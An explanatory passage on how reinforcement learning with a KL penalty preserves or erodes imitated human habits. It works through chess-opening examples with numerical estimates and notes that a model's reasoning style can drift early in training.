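Whether a human trait survives depends mainly on how much it lowers reward and how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting policy. Suppose players choose one of two openings 95% of the time, and the imitation policy copies this. If both openings win equally often, the best policy under a KL penalty keeps the share at exactly 95%. If the popular opening wins two percentage points less often, its average reward is 0.04 lower, counting wins as +1 and losses as −1. The best policy then plays it 93% of the time with a penalty weight of 0.1, and 26% of the time with a weight of 0.01.

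Without a penalty, long enough training should remove the inferior opening, but a small disadvantage is hard to detect. If the program plays the better opening in only 5% of its games, it needs about 50,000 games before a difference of two percentage points is twice the typical random error. A difference of 0.2 percentage points needs about 5 million games, roughly as many as AlphaGo Zero played in three days. Habits that cause a larger disadvantage can disappear much sooner, as the Italian Game did from CrazyAra's play.

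Even a human trait that doesn't lower reward can disappear if training has no penalty for losing it. Chance results can make one of two equally good habits slightly more common, and RL can widen that gap until the other disappears. The language of a model's reasoning can drift this way even if the new wording is no more useful than the old.

Short training leaves less time for such changes, but it doesn't protect all traits equally. Du and colleagues traced much of a small model's early gain to formatting. They found that about 86% of the total strengthening in its internal activity happened in the first 50 steps. Activity linked to connecting words and to the things described in the problem weakened. Reasoning improved more slowly, so a model's style can change well before its ability does.
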